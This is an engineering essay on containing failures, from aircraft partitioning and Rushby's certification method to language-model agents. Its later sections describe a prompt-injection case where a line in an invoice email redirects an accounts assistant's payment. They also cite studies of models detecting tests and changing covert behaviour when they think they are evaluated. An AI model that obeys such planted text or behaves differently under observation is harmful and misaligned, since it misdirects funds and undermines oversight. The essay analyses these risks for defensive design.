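# Containing failures in systems whose behaviour depends on context, and the limits of component boundaries

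## How engineers keep one component's failure from spreading

Fault containment is the branch of engineering that tries to keep a failure in one part of a system from damaging the rest. Engineers usually divide the system into components and control what can pass between them. Shipbuilders have long done this with watertight compartments, and aircraft designers do it with computers. The line around each component is its component boundary, and the component should affect its neighbours only through a stated interface, such as a cable that carries a known set of signals.

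The method works well when components affect one another only along routes that the designers know about, and when someone has written down what each component may rely on from the others. Language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, make both conditions hard to meet. Their behaviour depends on everything in the text they receive, and the people who connect other software to them often rely on undocumented behaviour. Much of the careful work on the method comes from aviation, where a designer must persuade a regulator that an aircraft is safe before it carries passengers.

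### Faults, errors and failures

Engineers distinguish between failures, errors and faults, although everyday speech uses the words interchangeably. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) sets out the standard definitions. A failure occurs when a system's service departs from correct service, as seen by an outside user. An error is the part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the known or supposed cause of an error.

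A billing program might skip the last line of any bill with more than fifty lines. The mistake in the code is the fault, which lies dormant until the program processes a long bill. The wrong total in the computer's memory is the error. The failure occurs when the customer receives the wrong bill. If a clerk catches the wrong total first, the error doesn't lead to a failure, and Avižienis and colleagues point out that this is true of many errors.

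A component is itself a system made of smaller components, and when it fails, its failure acts as a fault in the larger system around it. The chain repeats at each scale, and containment means breaking it somewhere. Avižienis and colleagues also count it as a failure when a component meets its specification (the statement of what it must do) but the specification did not adequately describe the job.

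### Regions that fail alone

The basic unit of containment is the fault-containment region. *A design approach for ultrareliable real-time systems* (Harper, Alger and Lala, 1991) defines it as a collection of components that keeps operating correctly whatever logical or electrical fault occurs outside it, and whose own faults cannot make hardware outside it fail.

Engineers keep a failure from spreading mainly by dividing the system into regions that are electrically and physically separate. Lala and Harper set out the requirements in *Architectural Principles for Safety-Critical Real-Time Applications* (1994). Each region needs its own power supply and clock. The connections between regions need enough electrical isolation to survive a short circuit to the highest voltage present, which may be 5 volts or 115. Where designers have to allow for flooding or a weapon hit, they put the regions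 in different bays of the aircraft or on either side of a bulkhead. These requirements make it impractical to turn every chip or circuit board into a region, so a realistic region is a whole computer.

Engineers accept this expense to make failures independent. Lala and Harper consider a computer that may fail at most once in a billion hours, built from redundant channels that each fail about once in ten thousand hours. If the failures are independent, the chance that two given channels both fail in the same hour is 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴, or 10⁻⁸, and for three channels it is 10⁻¹². But if one channel failure in a thousand comes from a cause that disables every channel at once, such as a shared power supply, the chance of losing them all is at least 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³, or 10⁻⁷, an hour. That is a hundred times the permitted rate, however many channels the designer adds.

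Hermann Kopetz, a computer scientist at the Vienna University of Technology, defines a fault-containment region in *The Fault Hypothesis for the Time-Triggered Architecture* (2004). It is a set of subsystems that share some resource a single fault can affect, and designers assume it fails independently of other regions. He warns about resources that people forget they are sharing, such as the electrical earth or the timing source. By his reasoning, a modern chip is one region, however many processors it holds, because they share the same silicon and power. An error detector on the same chip as the processors it monitors therefore cannot count as an independent check.

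A fault-containment region keeps a fault from spreading but can still let wrong data out. For example, a computer can be electrically isolated from its neighbours and still send them a false airspeed. Lala and Harper therefore also call for error containment, mostly by voting. Several sensors measure the same quantity, and the computers take the majority value. The computers then vote on one another's results. Finally, the actuator that moves the control surface has several inputs, so a correct majority can overpower an input that has gone to its maximum. A hardware interlock lets a majority of the computers switch off a faulty computer's outputs.

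A component that stops sending messages can still cause trouble if it keeps acting. Kopetz and Bauer's *The Time-Triggered Architecture* describes a car with one computer at each wheel and no mechanical link from the pedal to the brakes. If one computer fails, the other three redistribute the braking force and the car stops safely. However, if the computer at the right rear wheel can still receive messages but can't send them, the other three treat it as failed and redistribute the force while it continues to brake as before. To prevent this, Kopetz and Bauer use a protocol in which the computers continually compare their records of which ones are still working.

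### The fault hypothesis

No design survives every fault, so designers have to state which faults theirs should survive. Kopetz calls this statement, the fault hypothesis, the most important document in the design of a fault-tolerant system. It specifies the fault-containment regions, how each can fail and how often, how long detection takes, and how long the system then needs to repair its state.

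The number of units a system needs depends on how they are assumed to fail. According to Kopetz, surviving *k* failures takes *k* + 1 units if a failed unit always falls silent, 2*k* + 1 if the units stay synchronised so that a majority vote works, and 3*k* + 1 if a failed unit may do anything. For a single failure, that means two, three or four units. The last case covers Byzantine faults, in which a failed unit may even send conflicting information to different units. Lala and Harper favour designing for this case on practical grounds. In their example, a designer who relies on a list of likely failures must show that fewer than one fault in 100,000 would defeat the planned defences, and proving that to a sceptical regulator costs more than adding a fourth computer.

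Kopetz uses the term "assumption coverage" for the extent to which reality matches the hypothesis. Even a perfectly implemented design is only as dependable as its assumption coverage allows. Engineers can measure this coverage. Over more than ten years, research groups in several European countries injected millions of faults into test hardware, using software, alpha particles and other means. With no error detector, they saw roughly one failure that was not silent for every 50 that were. A local guardian, a device that cuts a computer off when it transmits outside its allotted time, reduced the ratio to about one in 1,000. With an independent central guardian, they saw no failures that were not silent. These figures concern only timing, and a guardian of this kind does not stop a wrong number that arrives on schedule.

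### From separate computers to shared ones

For a long time, much of the fault containment in aircraft was a by-product of giving functions separate computers. The autopilot had its own, and so did the autothrottle and the flight management system. These functions shared very little apart from some exchanged data, so a fault in one was unlikely to reach another. John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, described this as a "federated" architecture in *Partitioning in Avionics Architectures* (1999). He wrote the report, with funding from the US aviation regulator and NASA, because manufacturers wanted to move away from this arrangement.

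Cost was one reason to stop giving each function its own computers. The main functions of a large airliner could involve as many as 50 processors, and a single faulty one might keep the aircraft on the ground. Separation could also make an aircraft less safe if it divided functions that needed coordination. Thrust and pitch angle affect each other, but the autothrottle managed one and the autopilot the other, with nothing coordinating them, so each kept disturbing what the other controlled. Rushby quotes an engineer, Lambregts, on the "notorious coupling problem familiar to every pilot". He also says this artificial split led to some of the confusing modes that have contributed to fatal crashes.

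The replacement, integrated modular avionics, runs several functions on one shared computer system. Sharing creates new hazards. A faulty function might take processor time that the others need, overwrite their memory, or send commands to their actuators. The affected functions can do little to protect themselves, because their safeguards run on the same computer that the fault has disrupted. According to Rushby, the Soviet spacecraft Phobos I was lost because a keyboard buffer overflowed into the memory of a critical flight control function.

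Engineers use partitioning to stop one function's failure from spreading to others. Hardware or a trusted layer of software, outside the functions themselves, enforces the separation. Rushby distinguishes spatial from temporal partitioning. Spatial partitioning prevents software in one partition from changing another's code or private data, or from commanding its devices. It usually relies on a memory management unit, which is hardware that checks each memory address against a table that only the trusted layer can alter. Temporal partitioning ensures that one partition's behaviour cannot affect the service another gets from the processor or the network, including how promptly that service arrives.

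Rushby proposed a benchmark he called a Gold Standard, which requires a partitioned system to contain faults as well as an ideal system in which every partition has its own processor and all communication between partitions runs on dedicated lines. He also considered a simpler version, in which software in one partition must be wholly unaffected by software in the others, but saw that it would not work as written because aircraft functions send each other data that is meant to affect the receiver. The appeal of the simpler version is that a team could test its software with the other partitions empty and get the same behaviour later with them full.

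### Concorde's tyres and the limits of an interface

Regulators certify aircraft as wholes. In *Modular Certification*, Rushby (2001) asked whether they could instead certify a software component once, on its own, and reuse the result in other aircraft. His first answer was discouraging, and he illustrated it with the example of Concorde's tyres.

A tyre has few designed interfaces with the rest of an aircraft, and engineers can specify them in advance. It carries load between the wheel and the runway, and it gives off heat inside the wheel bay after the crew retract the landing gear. On 25 July 2000 an Air France Concorde crashed at Gonesse, just after take-off from Paris, killing all 109 people aboard and four on the ground, according to Aviation Safety Network. A tyre had come apart during the take-off run, probably after it ran over a piece of metal, according to *Concorde Recommendations*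 (2022), a text by the French accident investigators, BEA, that carries this later date on the US regulator's website. Debris from the tyre struck a fuel tank in the wing, although the tyre had no designed interface with the tank.

Rushby wrote that a disintegrating tyre "can penetrate the wing tanks", which was also the early view of the Concorde crash investigators. By January 2001 they thought that shock waves had ruptured the tank from within, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Concorde Crash Report Offers New Details of Tire Debris' Role* (2001). BEA's *Concorde Findings* (2022) lists a puncture in the tank, 10 millimetres by 40, but concludes that the pressure surge from a penetrating object could not have torn out the large piece of tank found on the runway. The stated cause, which the accident archive BAAA reproduces, is that a piece of tyre struck the tank at one point, and the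 energy travelled through the deforming skin and the moving fuel and ripped the tank open at another. The correction supports Rushby's argument, because someone who had armoured the tank against piercing debris might still have missed the mechanism that ruptured it.

The investigators judged tyre blow-outs to be "not an improbable event on Concorde", as Learmount reported for the trade publication FlightGlobal.

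Most of the problems that interfaces miss are mundane. In slides titled *Composition of Critical Properties*, Rushby says that carmakers can need six months to get an engine and a transmission, each with its own control system, to work together. The transmission is meant to signal the engine to ease off during a gear change, for example, but the time goes into the unanticipated consequences of such interactions and into low-level details like timing.

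### Rushby's method, step by step

Rushby concluded that modular certification is infeasible in general, because hazards can spread between components by routes their interfaces don't describe. He found a narrower case in which it might work, that of software running on a partitioned computer. Software can't throw debris at its neighbours as a burst tyre can. If partitioning holds, a faulty component also can't touch its neighbours' memory, computing time or communications. According to Rushby, it can then cause harm only by supplying faulty data or by performing its own function incorrectly.

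The second ingredient is assume-guarantee reasoning. To certify component A, engineers prove what it guarantees under stated assumptions about component B. They do the same for B, then check that each component's guarantees meet the other's assumptions. The argument can be circular, because "A behaves if B behaves" and "B behaves if A behaves" are both true of a system in which both misbehave. Sound versions avoid this by reasoning forward in time, so that each component's good behaviour at one step depends only on the other's at earlier steps. Rushby points to a rule of this kind by the computer scientist Kenneth McMillan, which Rushby had checked with a mechanical theorem prover.

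Programmers had used assume-guarantee reasoning to show that software works when everything around it works. A certifier also needs to know what happens when something around it has failed, so Rushby splits each component's assumptions and guarantees into a normal set and one or more abnormal sets. He arranges these in levels, with 0 for normal service and higher numbers for worse service.

The levels allow him to state a property he calls controlled failure. If a component has internal faults of severity *i*, and each component it interacts with delivers guarantees at level *i* or better, then it must itself deliver level *i* or better. In symbols, with *f* for the severity of a component's own faults and *g* for the level it delivers:

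*g*(component) ≤ max( *f*(component), worst *g* among its neighbours )

If every component satisfies this condition, no component ends up at a worse level than the system's worst internal fault. A level-1 fault may degrade neighbouring components to level 1, but it can't make each successive component worse than the last. Under every combination of faults in the hypothesis, each component must also perform its own function safely and meet at least one of its guarantees.

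Finally, a component should never let another control its progress. Suppose A sends data to B and waits for an acknowledgement before going on. If B fails, the acknowledgement never comes and A stops too, even though waiting seems to make delivery more reliable. Rushby takes the remedy from Kopetz, who calls an interface "elementary" if control runs only one way across it. In Kopetz and Bauer's version, the sender writes its latest value into its own memory, the network copies the value across on a fixed timetable, and the receiver reads its copy whenever it is ready, so neither waits for the other. The receiver must therefore be able to cope with old data.

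### An engine controller and a thrust reverser

Rushby's running example has two components. One is the software that controls a jet engine, and the other controls the thrust reverser, which redirects the engine's thrust forwards to slow the aircraft after landing. In normal operation the reverser uses sensor data from the engine controller. Rushby gives no table of levels for the pair, but an illustrative one built around the details he does give might look like this.

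| Level | The engine controller guarantees | The thrust reverser guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (normal) | It controls the engine and sends fresh, accurate data | It opens on command after landing and reports its position |
| 1 | It controls the engine, but its data may be old or missing | It stays locked shut and reports that it is unavailable |
| 2 | A mechanical backup runs the engine or shuts it down safely, and no data arrive | It stays locked shut and may report nothing |

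Suppose the engine controller loses a sensor and its data stop updating. This is a level-1 fault. The reverser's software checks the age of the data, finds them stale and keeps the reverser locked, which is also level 1. Losing the reverser on landing is a nuisance for the pilots. The engineers must then check whether the engine controller can still deliver level 1 when the reverser is unavailable. It can if it needs nothing from the reverser to control the engine, and the failure spreads no further. But if the controller were written to wait for the reverser to acknowledge each message, the locked reverser might stall it, and the loss of one sensor would lead to the loss of the engine.

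Level 2 shows why partitioning has to come first. If the controller's software crashes, it can't be relied on to guarantee anything. The guarantee has to come from the separate mechanical backup, which works only if the crash can't affect it. Shutting the engine down counts as safe because the aircraft has another. Lala and Harper note that commercial engine controllers are usually designed to cause no more than about one in-flight shutdown per million flight hours per engine, a much looser requirement than the one for flight controls, which can't be safely switched off.

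The table does not cover data that are fresh, correctly formatted and wrong. Suppose the controller sends data that make an engine at high thrust appear to be idling. These data would pass the age check and any check for corruption in transit. The engineers would have to think of this case, add a row for it, and give the reverser other evidence to compare against, such as a second sensor. Partitioning can't catch the error, because the bad value arrives through the proper channel. Rushby said that the approach still needed a formal treatment to establish that it was sound and adequate, and that it would be practical only where components do not depend on each other in strong or complicated ways.

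### Bulkheads and circuit breakers

Online services use bulkheads, a lighter and roughly similar form of temporal partitioning named after the walls between a ship's compartments. A shopping site may call dozens of other services to build one page. If the recommendation service becomes slow, requests waiting for it can tie up all the site's workers. With bulkheads, the site reserves a limited pool of workers for calls to each service, so the slow service exhausts only its own pool and the rest of the page still loads.

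A circuit breaker keeps callers from waiting for replies that may never come, which applies Rushby's advice about flow of control in another setting. After a service has failed several times in a row, the breaker stops sending it requests for a while and immediately returns an error or a default answer. It then lets a few requests through to see whether the service has recovered. Both devices respond to slowness, overload and outright errors, but neither catches a service that promptly returns a wrong answer, such as an incorrect price.

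### Language models, context and agents

A language model is a program that takes in text and calculates how likely each possible next fragment is. Software around the model picks a fragment, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating until the answer is complete. Developers train the model rather than writing the rules that produce its answers. They automatically adjust a very large number of numerical settings until the model predicts a huge body of text well, then train it further to follow instructions.

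The context is everything the model receives to produce one output. It can include the operator's standing instructions, the user's request, documents that other software fetched, and earlier turns of the conversation. The model usually receives all of this as a single long sequence.

An agent is a language model that chooses and carries out actions through software tools, usually over many steps. The operator's instructions list the available tools, and the model writes a request in an agreed format, naming a tool and the inputs to give it. Ordinary software reads the request, runs the tool and adds the result to the context. The model then runs again with the longer context and produces either another request or a final answer.

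A company's accounts department might use an assistant of this kind. When a supplier emails a 1,840-euro invoice for printer paper, the assistant reads it, looks up the supplier and the matching order in the company's records, and sends the payment service a request with the supplier's number, the amount, the bank account and a reference. The payment service is conventional software. It rejects any request with a missing field or an unknown supplier, and holds any request above 10,000 euros until a person approves it.

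By the older standards, this design is respectable. The model and the payment service run on separate machines, and neither can write to the other's memory. The payment service limits how many requests it will accept in an hour, so a runaway assistant can't overload it. The remaining risks are those left over in Rushby's analysis, faulty data or a job done wrongly. The payment service would accept a request to pay this supplier 1,840 euros into somebody else's bank account, because the request would have all its fields filled in, name a known supplier and fall well below the limit.

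## Why context-dependent behaviour weakens component boundaries

A wrong bank account could enter the assistant's payment request from almost anywhere in its context, such as the supplier's email, an out-of-date record or an earlier message in the conversation. To rule the error out, engineers would need a guarantee about the model that holds whatever those texts contain. Such a guarantee is much harder to get than one about the payment service.

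### Inputs and contexts

A conventional component has a declared set of inputs, X, and a guarantee that covers all of them. If *f* is the program and S is its specification, the guarantee is:

for every *x* in X, *f*(*x*) satisfies S

The payment service's specification requires a person to approve any payment above 10,000 euros before it goes out. An engineer can check that the service does this by reading the code that compares the amount with the limit, without testing every amount.

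Arguments of this kind can cover infinitely many inputs. In *Learning-Augmented Algorithms*, Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026) use the example of a skier who can rent skis for 1 a day or buy them for a fixed price, say 10, without knowing how long she will ski. She rents for nine days and buys on the tenth. If she stops before the tenth day, she has paid the minimum. If she continues, she has paid 19 when she could have paid 10. So she pays less than twice the minimum however long she skis. Zhao and colleagues survey algorithms that keep a limit of this sort while taking advice from a learned predictor, even when the advice is badly wrong. They caution that extending such a guarantee to advice from a language model would require a new mathematical model and proof.

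A language model contains no line of code that an engineer could read to settle the question. The software around it draws each output *y* from a probability distribution *p*(*y* | *c*), where *c* is the whole context. The corresponding guarantee would be:

for every context *c*, P(*y* is unacceptable | *c*) ≤ ε

Here ε is the failure rate the designers will accept. Tests usually estimate a weaker measure, the average failure rate over the contexts the testers chose. An average of one failure in a thousand might mean a small risk in every context, or certain failure in one context out of a thousand. In the second case, a supplier whose standard email footer triggers the failure will trigger it every month.

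Suppose the accounts assistant's context has five parts (the operator's instructions, the user's request, the supplier's email, the company's records and the earlier conversation), and each part has twenty variants. Any part can change the effect of any other, so testing every combination once would take 20⁵, or 3.2 million, tests, which is 37 days at one test a second. If each part affected the output independently, 100 tests would be enough. Component boundaries are valuable largely because they limit these interactions, which lets testers check each part separately.

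A single run isn't enough either, because the same context can produce different outputs. Temperature controls how randomly the software picks each fragment of text, and engineers can reduce the variation by setting it to zero. O'Neill (2026) points out in *Grounded Inference* that some variation remains even then, because parallel processors add numbers in varying orders, which changes the rounding.

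*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes how context-dependent behaviour affects the safety case, the structured argument that a system is acceptably safe. Traditional safety cases assume that the same inputs produce the same outputs and that engineers understand how the components behave. Generative models undermine both assumptions. A supplier may also update a model without telling the companies that rent it, so even a complete set of tests could describe a model that is no longer in use.

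### What partitioning still protects

Rushby had aircraft software in mind, and applying his conditions to language models is an inference that he didn't make there himself.

Partitioning protects memory and computing time from a language model just as effectively as from any other component. If the assistant crashes, the payment service keeps running. But partitioning does not remove the two risks on Rushby's list, faulty data and a job done wrongly. Aircraft designers can keep these risks manageable because a false airspeed can affect the receiving program only in the ways its code allows, and engineers can read that code. They have no comparably short list of the effects a sentence can have on a language model.

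Rushby's *Compositional Certification* uses "composability" to mean that a component keeps its properties when engineers put it inside a larger system. In avionics, partitioning is supposed to ensure this. But a language model can lose a property it showed in testing even when the partitions around it work perfectly, because the larger system puts new text into its context.

Rushby's advice that no component should let another control its progress is especially hard to follow with an agent. In a conventional program, incoming data can select among branches that a programmer wrote. An agent's next action comes from the model's output, which depends on all the text in the context, so a supplier who can send the agent an email has some influence over what it does next.

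The model receives the operator's instructions in the same way as the email. O'Neill argues that a prompt, the text someone gives a model, should be thought of as shifting the probabilities of the next fragment, not as a command. Other text in the context can shift them back. Developers train models to give the operator's instructions more weight, which helps, but the weighting is itself learned behaviour. An attacker can exploit this by hiding instructions in text the model will read, a technique known as prompt injection. Vinay (2025), in *Failure Modes in LLM Systems*, traces the weakness to software that simply joins users' text onto the prompt. Some defences try to keep data and instructions apart, and these are part of the case for isolating the model.

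Context-dependent behaviour can weaken a component boundary even when the interface is what Kopetz calls "elementary", meaning that control runs only one way. When a supplier emails an assistant, the interface looks elementary because the assistant never has to wait for or acknowledge anything, but the email can still change which tool the assistant uses next.

### One line in an invoice

Suppose the email with the 1,840-euro invoice for printer paper has an extra line near the bottom. According to this line, the supplier has changed banks, the customer's finance team has already approved the change, and payment should go to the account below.

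The mail software checks the message for viruses, finds none and delivers it. The assistant asks for the supplier's record and the matching order, and the records service correctly returns both. The context now contains the old account number from the records, the new one from the email, and a plausible reason to use the new one. A good model may detect the conflict and refer it to a person, or it may write a payment request with the new account number. That request passes every check in the payment service, which sends the money.

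Every component has stayed within its permissions. The mail software may deliver mail, the assistant may request payments, and the payment service may pay known suppliers. Nobody had written down that the account must match the company's records, but a better specification could include that requirement.

In Rushby's scheme of levels, a component should deliver normal service if it has no internal fault and its neighbours all deliver normal service. By every check in the system, the assistant meets those conditions, yet it sends a bad request. This would be consistent with Rushby's rule if the model had a fault all along that could lie dormant until this email arrived, like the mistake in the billing program that appears only on long bills. But engineers could then apply the rule only if they knew which contexts trigger the fault, so they would again need a guarantee over all contexts.

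The same trick would work on a conventional program that copied account numbers out of emails. But a programmer would have decided that emails may supply account numbers, and a reviewer could find that decision in the code and reverse it. The extra line could change only the account number. With the assistant, a line in the same place might change the amount, delay a payment to another supplier, or cause the assistant to leave this payment out of its weekly report. If the assistant handles the next invoice in the same session, the line is still in its context.

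The supplier does not have to be dishonest, either. The line could be left over in a footer from a change of bank two years ago.

### Failures that look like answers

Rushby's abnormal guarantees help only if a component can detect that something near it has failed. The thrust reverser can respond to stale data because it can detect the problem from the data's age.

A wrong answer from a language model often gives no sign that it is wrong. O'Neill argues that when a conventional program tries to use a value it has lost, it will often raise an error that other software can catch. A model in the same position is liable to supply a plausible value of its own, without triggering an error handler. Vinay similarly argues that in chains of components, later tools act on invented information because nothing marks it as invented. Both argue from how the systems work and have not measured how often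 this happens.

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested 19 models on long series of edits to documents from 52 professional fields, including computer code, crystallography and music notation. Even the leading models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4, had corrupted an average of 25% of the content by the end. The errors were sparse but severe, and they accumulated without warning. A component that received one of these documents would have had no signal to trigger its abnormal behaviour.

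### The same task in different contexts

How much context matters in practice is an empirical question, best tested by keeping the task the same and changing only what surrounds it.

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split each of 600 instructions, for tasks such as writing code, querying databases and solving arithmetic problems, into pieces. In one problem, a boy makes 20 snowballs an hour while two melt every 15 minutes, and the model has to work out how long he needs to have 60. The model received the whole problem at once in one condition, and in another a simulated user revealed it a piece at a time. If the model answers before the user mentions the melting, it might give three hours instead of the intended five.

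Across 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, performance fell by an average of 39% when the instructions came in pieces over a conversation. When the models received all the pieces at once as a list, performance stayed at 95.1% of the original level, so the rewording explains little of the loss. Each conversation ended as soon as the model gave a correct answer, so the models often had several attempts, and the test was not biased against conversation.

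Most of the damage was to reliability. Laban and colleagues ran every conversation ten times. Scores in good runs (the 90th percentile) fell by only 16%, but the gap between good and bad runs (the 10th percentile) more than doubled. The models could often still do the task, but much less consistently. They tended to guess at missing details early and then stick to their guesses. Setting the temperature to zero still left a gap of around 30 percentage points for the two models tested this way. Models that write out their reasoning before answering did no better than the others.

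When Laban's team repeated the experiment on models from GPT-5 onward, the average loss fell from 39% to 33%, and some models lost only 10 to 20% on Python programming, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, applied the same design to question-answering systems that look up documents before each reply. Across ten models and 1.5 million simulated conversations, answer quality fell by 11.7% when the search used everything the user had said so far, and by 16.3% when it used only the latest message. For some search methods, repeating the earlier messages at each turn nearly eliminated the loss, which suggests that the design of the surrounding system matters. The smaller losses in this study don't show progress over time, because the tasks were different and many of the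 models were small.

*MIRAGE* (2026), a test of whether assistants can still use earlier evidence as a conversation grows, shows the strongest sign of improvement. GPT-5 kept 94% of the answers it had got right at the start. The open-weight models did much worse.

Adding irrelevant material can also make models less accurate. *Wrong and More Confident* (Akimitsu, 2026) tested 38 models on two versions of 60 graduate economics problems. One version included a passage, typically 37 words long, that looked relevant but had no bearing on the answer. Each model answered both versions five times, with and without a request for an explanation. The extra passage lowered accuracy by 12.3 percentage points, from 58.7% on the clean problems, and 37 of the 38 models did worse. Models that reason by default were more accurate on the clean problems but lost about as much accuracy as the rest.

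| When asked to explain the answer | Clean problem | With the irrelevant passage |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer correct | 62.2% | 49.1% |
| Explanation given | 93.2% | 92.4% |
| Answer follows from the reasoning shown | 85.9% | 84.6% |

A checker that looked only for a complete explanation with a matching conclusion would have detected almost nothing. The damage was also greatest on the problems that the models rated as easy, which a human reviewer may be least inclined to check. This is a single-author preprint that covers one subject and uses a language model as the grader, although a second model agreed with 97.6% of the grades in a sample.

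Other results are more encouraging. In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026), models had to follow a four-step deduction among a growing number of irrelevant rules. Several small open models still scored 100% with 128 such rules, though one reasoning model, a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, fell to 65% with 64. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) may explain part of the difference between these results and Akimitsu's. In its tests, accuracy fell further when the distracting material resembled the question, and the models spent longer reasoning about it. If so, the amount of irrelevant text matters less than whether it looks relevant. That would be a problem for an invoice assistant, because a misleading line in an invoice will usually be about payment and so look relevant.

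An approval decision can change even when a document's content doesn't, because it can depend on something few people would think to list, such as the file format. *Not as Sweet by Another Name* (2026) tested four kinds of document-processing system on identical content in four file formats. Switching the format flipped many of the decisions, although sending each document in a format that suited the system removed much of the problem.

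### Signs of a test

Engineers collect evidence about a component by testing it, but for a language model the test is part of the context. If the model can distinguish a test from real use, it may behave differently during testing.

Recent models can often distinguish tests from real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), researchers asked GPT-5.2 directly whether records of its work came from an evaluation. It answered yes for 98.9 to 100% of the records from each kind of traditional test, and for 5.38% of real conversations. For simulated conversations designed to resemble real use, the rates were at most 2.6 times the rate for real conversations.

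Experiments that change a model's awareness of being tested, while keeping the task the same, give more direct evidence that this awareness affects behaviour than showing that models can recognise tests. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews several. Schoen and colleagues (2025) inserted thoughts about being tested into models' written reasoning, or removed them, and the rate of covert actions changed. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) adjusted models' internal signals to make them more or less aware of a test, which also changed behaviour relevant to safety. However, the size and even the direction of the effect varied between models, so engineers can't correct for it by assuming that every model behaves better when it thinks it is being tested.

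The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, distinguishes two reasons why a model might suspect a test. The task itself may look suspicious, for example because the stakes are unusually high. The same task would then raise the same suspicion in real use, so the test result may still be a fair guide to how the model will behave there. The suspicion may instead come from the surroundings, such as implausibly tidy files. This is worse for a certifier, because the surroundings will be different in real use.

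### Ordinary software also depends on its state

Ordinary software has also always depended on more than its immediate input. Burgess (2019), in *Locality, Statefulness, and Causality in Distributed Information Systems*, argues that no process is truly stateless, because its behaviour depends on configuration files, databases, the contents of memory and the source code itself. In theory, programmers can write functions that always return the same output for the same input, but Burgess observes that system faults and disturbances from the environment often prevent this in practice. The payment service depends on its settings too. If someone enters the wrong limit there, the service will let large payments through without any sign of trouble.

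Much of the difference between models and conventional programs is therefore a matter of degree. Conventional programs also return wrong answers silently, as the billing program did. But a model's context is usually larger than the state a conventional program uses to make a single decision. It also changes with every request, and strangers may write part of it.

Even the confusion of data with instructions has a precedent. Attackers have long typed fragments of database commands into the name fields of websites, and carelessly written sites have run them. Programmers reliably prevent this by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database works out the command's structure first and then treats whatever arrives in the name field as a name. This works because the database's language has a strict grammar with a fixed place for values. A language model's context usually has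 no place where text is guaranteed to count only as data, and in this respect it differs from conventional software in kind, not just degree. An engineer can trace which settings and records affect the payment service's decision, then lock them or move them behind a partition, but the assistant's decision can be affected by any sentence in its context.

GPT-5's stability in *MIRAGE* and the perfect scores among 128 irrelevant rules show that some models can ignore a great deal that shouldn't matter. Engineers could use such results as they use a sensor's measured failure rate. But they couldn't use them to rule out a route by which one component can harm another, as Rushby used partitioning, because nothing outside the model forces it to ignore irrelevant text.

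## The case for writing better specifications

The payment service would have stopped the payment to the false bank account if it had enforced one added requirement, that the account in a payment request must match the company's records. On this view, many failures of systems built on language models have ordinary causes, and engineers can deal with them as they do other software failures, by writing down what each part must do and checking that it does.

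A specification helps contain failures in two ways. When a system fails, engineers can find the faulty component by comparing each component's output with what the specification requires for the input it received. When they repair that component, they can expect the repair not to make the whole system less correct. Neither benefit is guaranteed in a system of learned components.

### A tax calculator and a caption writer

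*Feature Interactions on Steroids* (Kästner, Kang and Apel, 2021) illustrates both benefits with a deliberately ordinary program that computes taxes. One component works out the taxpayer's income, another the deductions, some of which depend on income, and a third writes the return. If the deductions are wrong even though the deductions component received the right income, that component is at fault. If it received the wrong income and handled that figure correctly, the income component is at fault. Fixing a bug may expose a second one that was already there, hidden by the first. Getting 98% of returns right would not make the program acceptable.

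They contrast this with a picture-captioning system that Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016) analysed in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*. It has three learned components. A detector lists words that seem to fit the picture, from a vocabulary of 1,000, and gives each a score. A language model, much simpler than those behind chatbots, turns the words into 500 likely sentences without access to the picture. A ranker then compares the sentences with the picture and picks one.

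For a picture with no blender in it, the system produced "a blender sitting on top of a cake". The detector had listed "blender" with a score of only 0.57. The language model had built an implausible sentence around the word, but placed that sentence 108th out of 500. The ranker picked it despite the detector's low score, though none of the other leading candidates was much good. Every component did something slightly wrong, and no specification establishes which of them should have done better.

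Another picture shows how a repair can introduce a new error. The original caption described a teddy bear sitting on a computer, although the picture contained no computer. Removing "computer" from the detector's list and giving full scores to the things that were really there produced a caption about a person wearing glasses and holding a teddy bear, but the picture contained no person either. The language model rated a teddy bear in glasses as unlikely, and a sentence with a person in it as more plausible.

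Nushi's team measured such effects on 1,000 pictures. They paid online workers to correct one component's output by hand, ran the rest of the system on the corrected version, and asked workers to judge the captions.

| What the workers corrected | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.8% |
| The detector's activities (such as "holding") | 57.1% |
| The detector's objects | 69.1% |
| The detector's objects and activities | 68.0% |
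| The language model's sentences | 59.3% |
| The ranker's choice | 73.6% |
| All three components | 86.9% |

Perfecting the list of activities did not help, and the slight fall may be chance. The system's designers had expected improving the detector to help most, but improving the ranker did. Machine-learning engineers describe this kind of entanglement with the slogan "changing anything changes everything". Still, the full set of corrections cost only $1,850 and showed the designers where to work next, so engineers can debug a system without specifications if they experiment on the whole system.

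### Relying on what nobody promised

Conventional specifications also leave some behaviour undefined, and other people's software tends to depend on it. According to Nordic APIs' *What Does Hyrum’s Law Mean for API Design?*, the Google engineer Hyrum Wright observed what developers call Hyrum's law: once an interface has enough users, "all observable behaviors of your system will be depended on by somebody", regardless of what is in the contract.

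Shaw (2026), in *Correctness, confidence, and context*, gives an example from a computer chip factory. An engineer named Binns was responsible for software that measured the silicon wafers and collected some data purely for its own use. When he changed what it collected, other teams complained, because they had started using the private data. Even fixing a bug could cause trouble, because a team that had adjusted for the bug would keep adjusting after it was fixed. The teddy bear caption may have gone wrong in much the same way, since a learned component can come to compensate for the usual mistakes of the one before it.

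A specification can also fail when an input falls just outside its limits. Kopetz calls this a slightly-off-specification failure. Suppose every receiver on a network must accept any message that arrives within a certain window of time. Real receivers accept messages over a slightly wider window, and the extra width varies from one to the next. If a faulty sender transmits slightly too late, some receivers accept the message and others reject it, even though they all meet the specification. If the message is a command to brake, and only the two wheels on the left accept it, the car turns.

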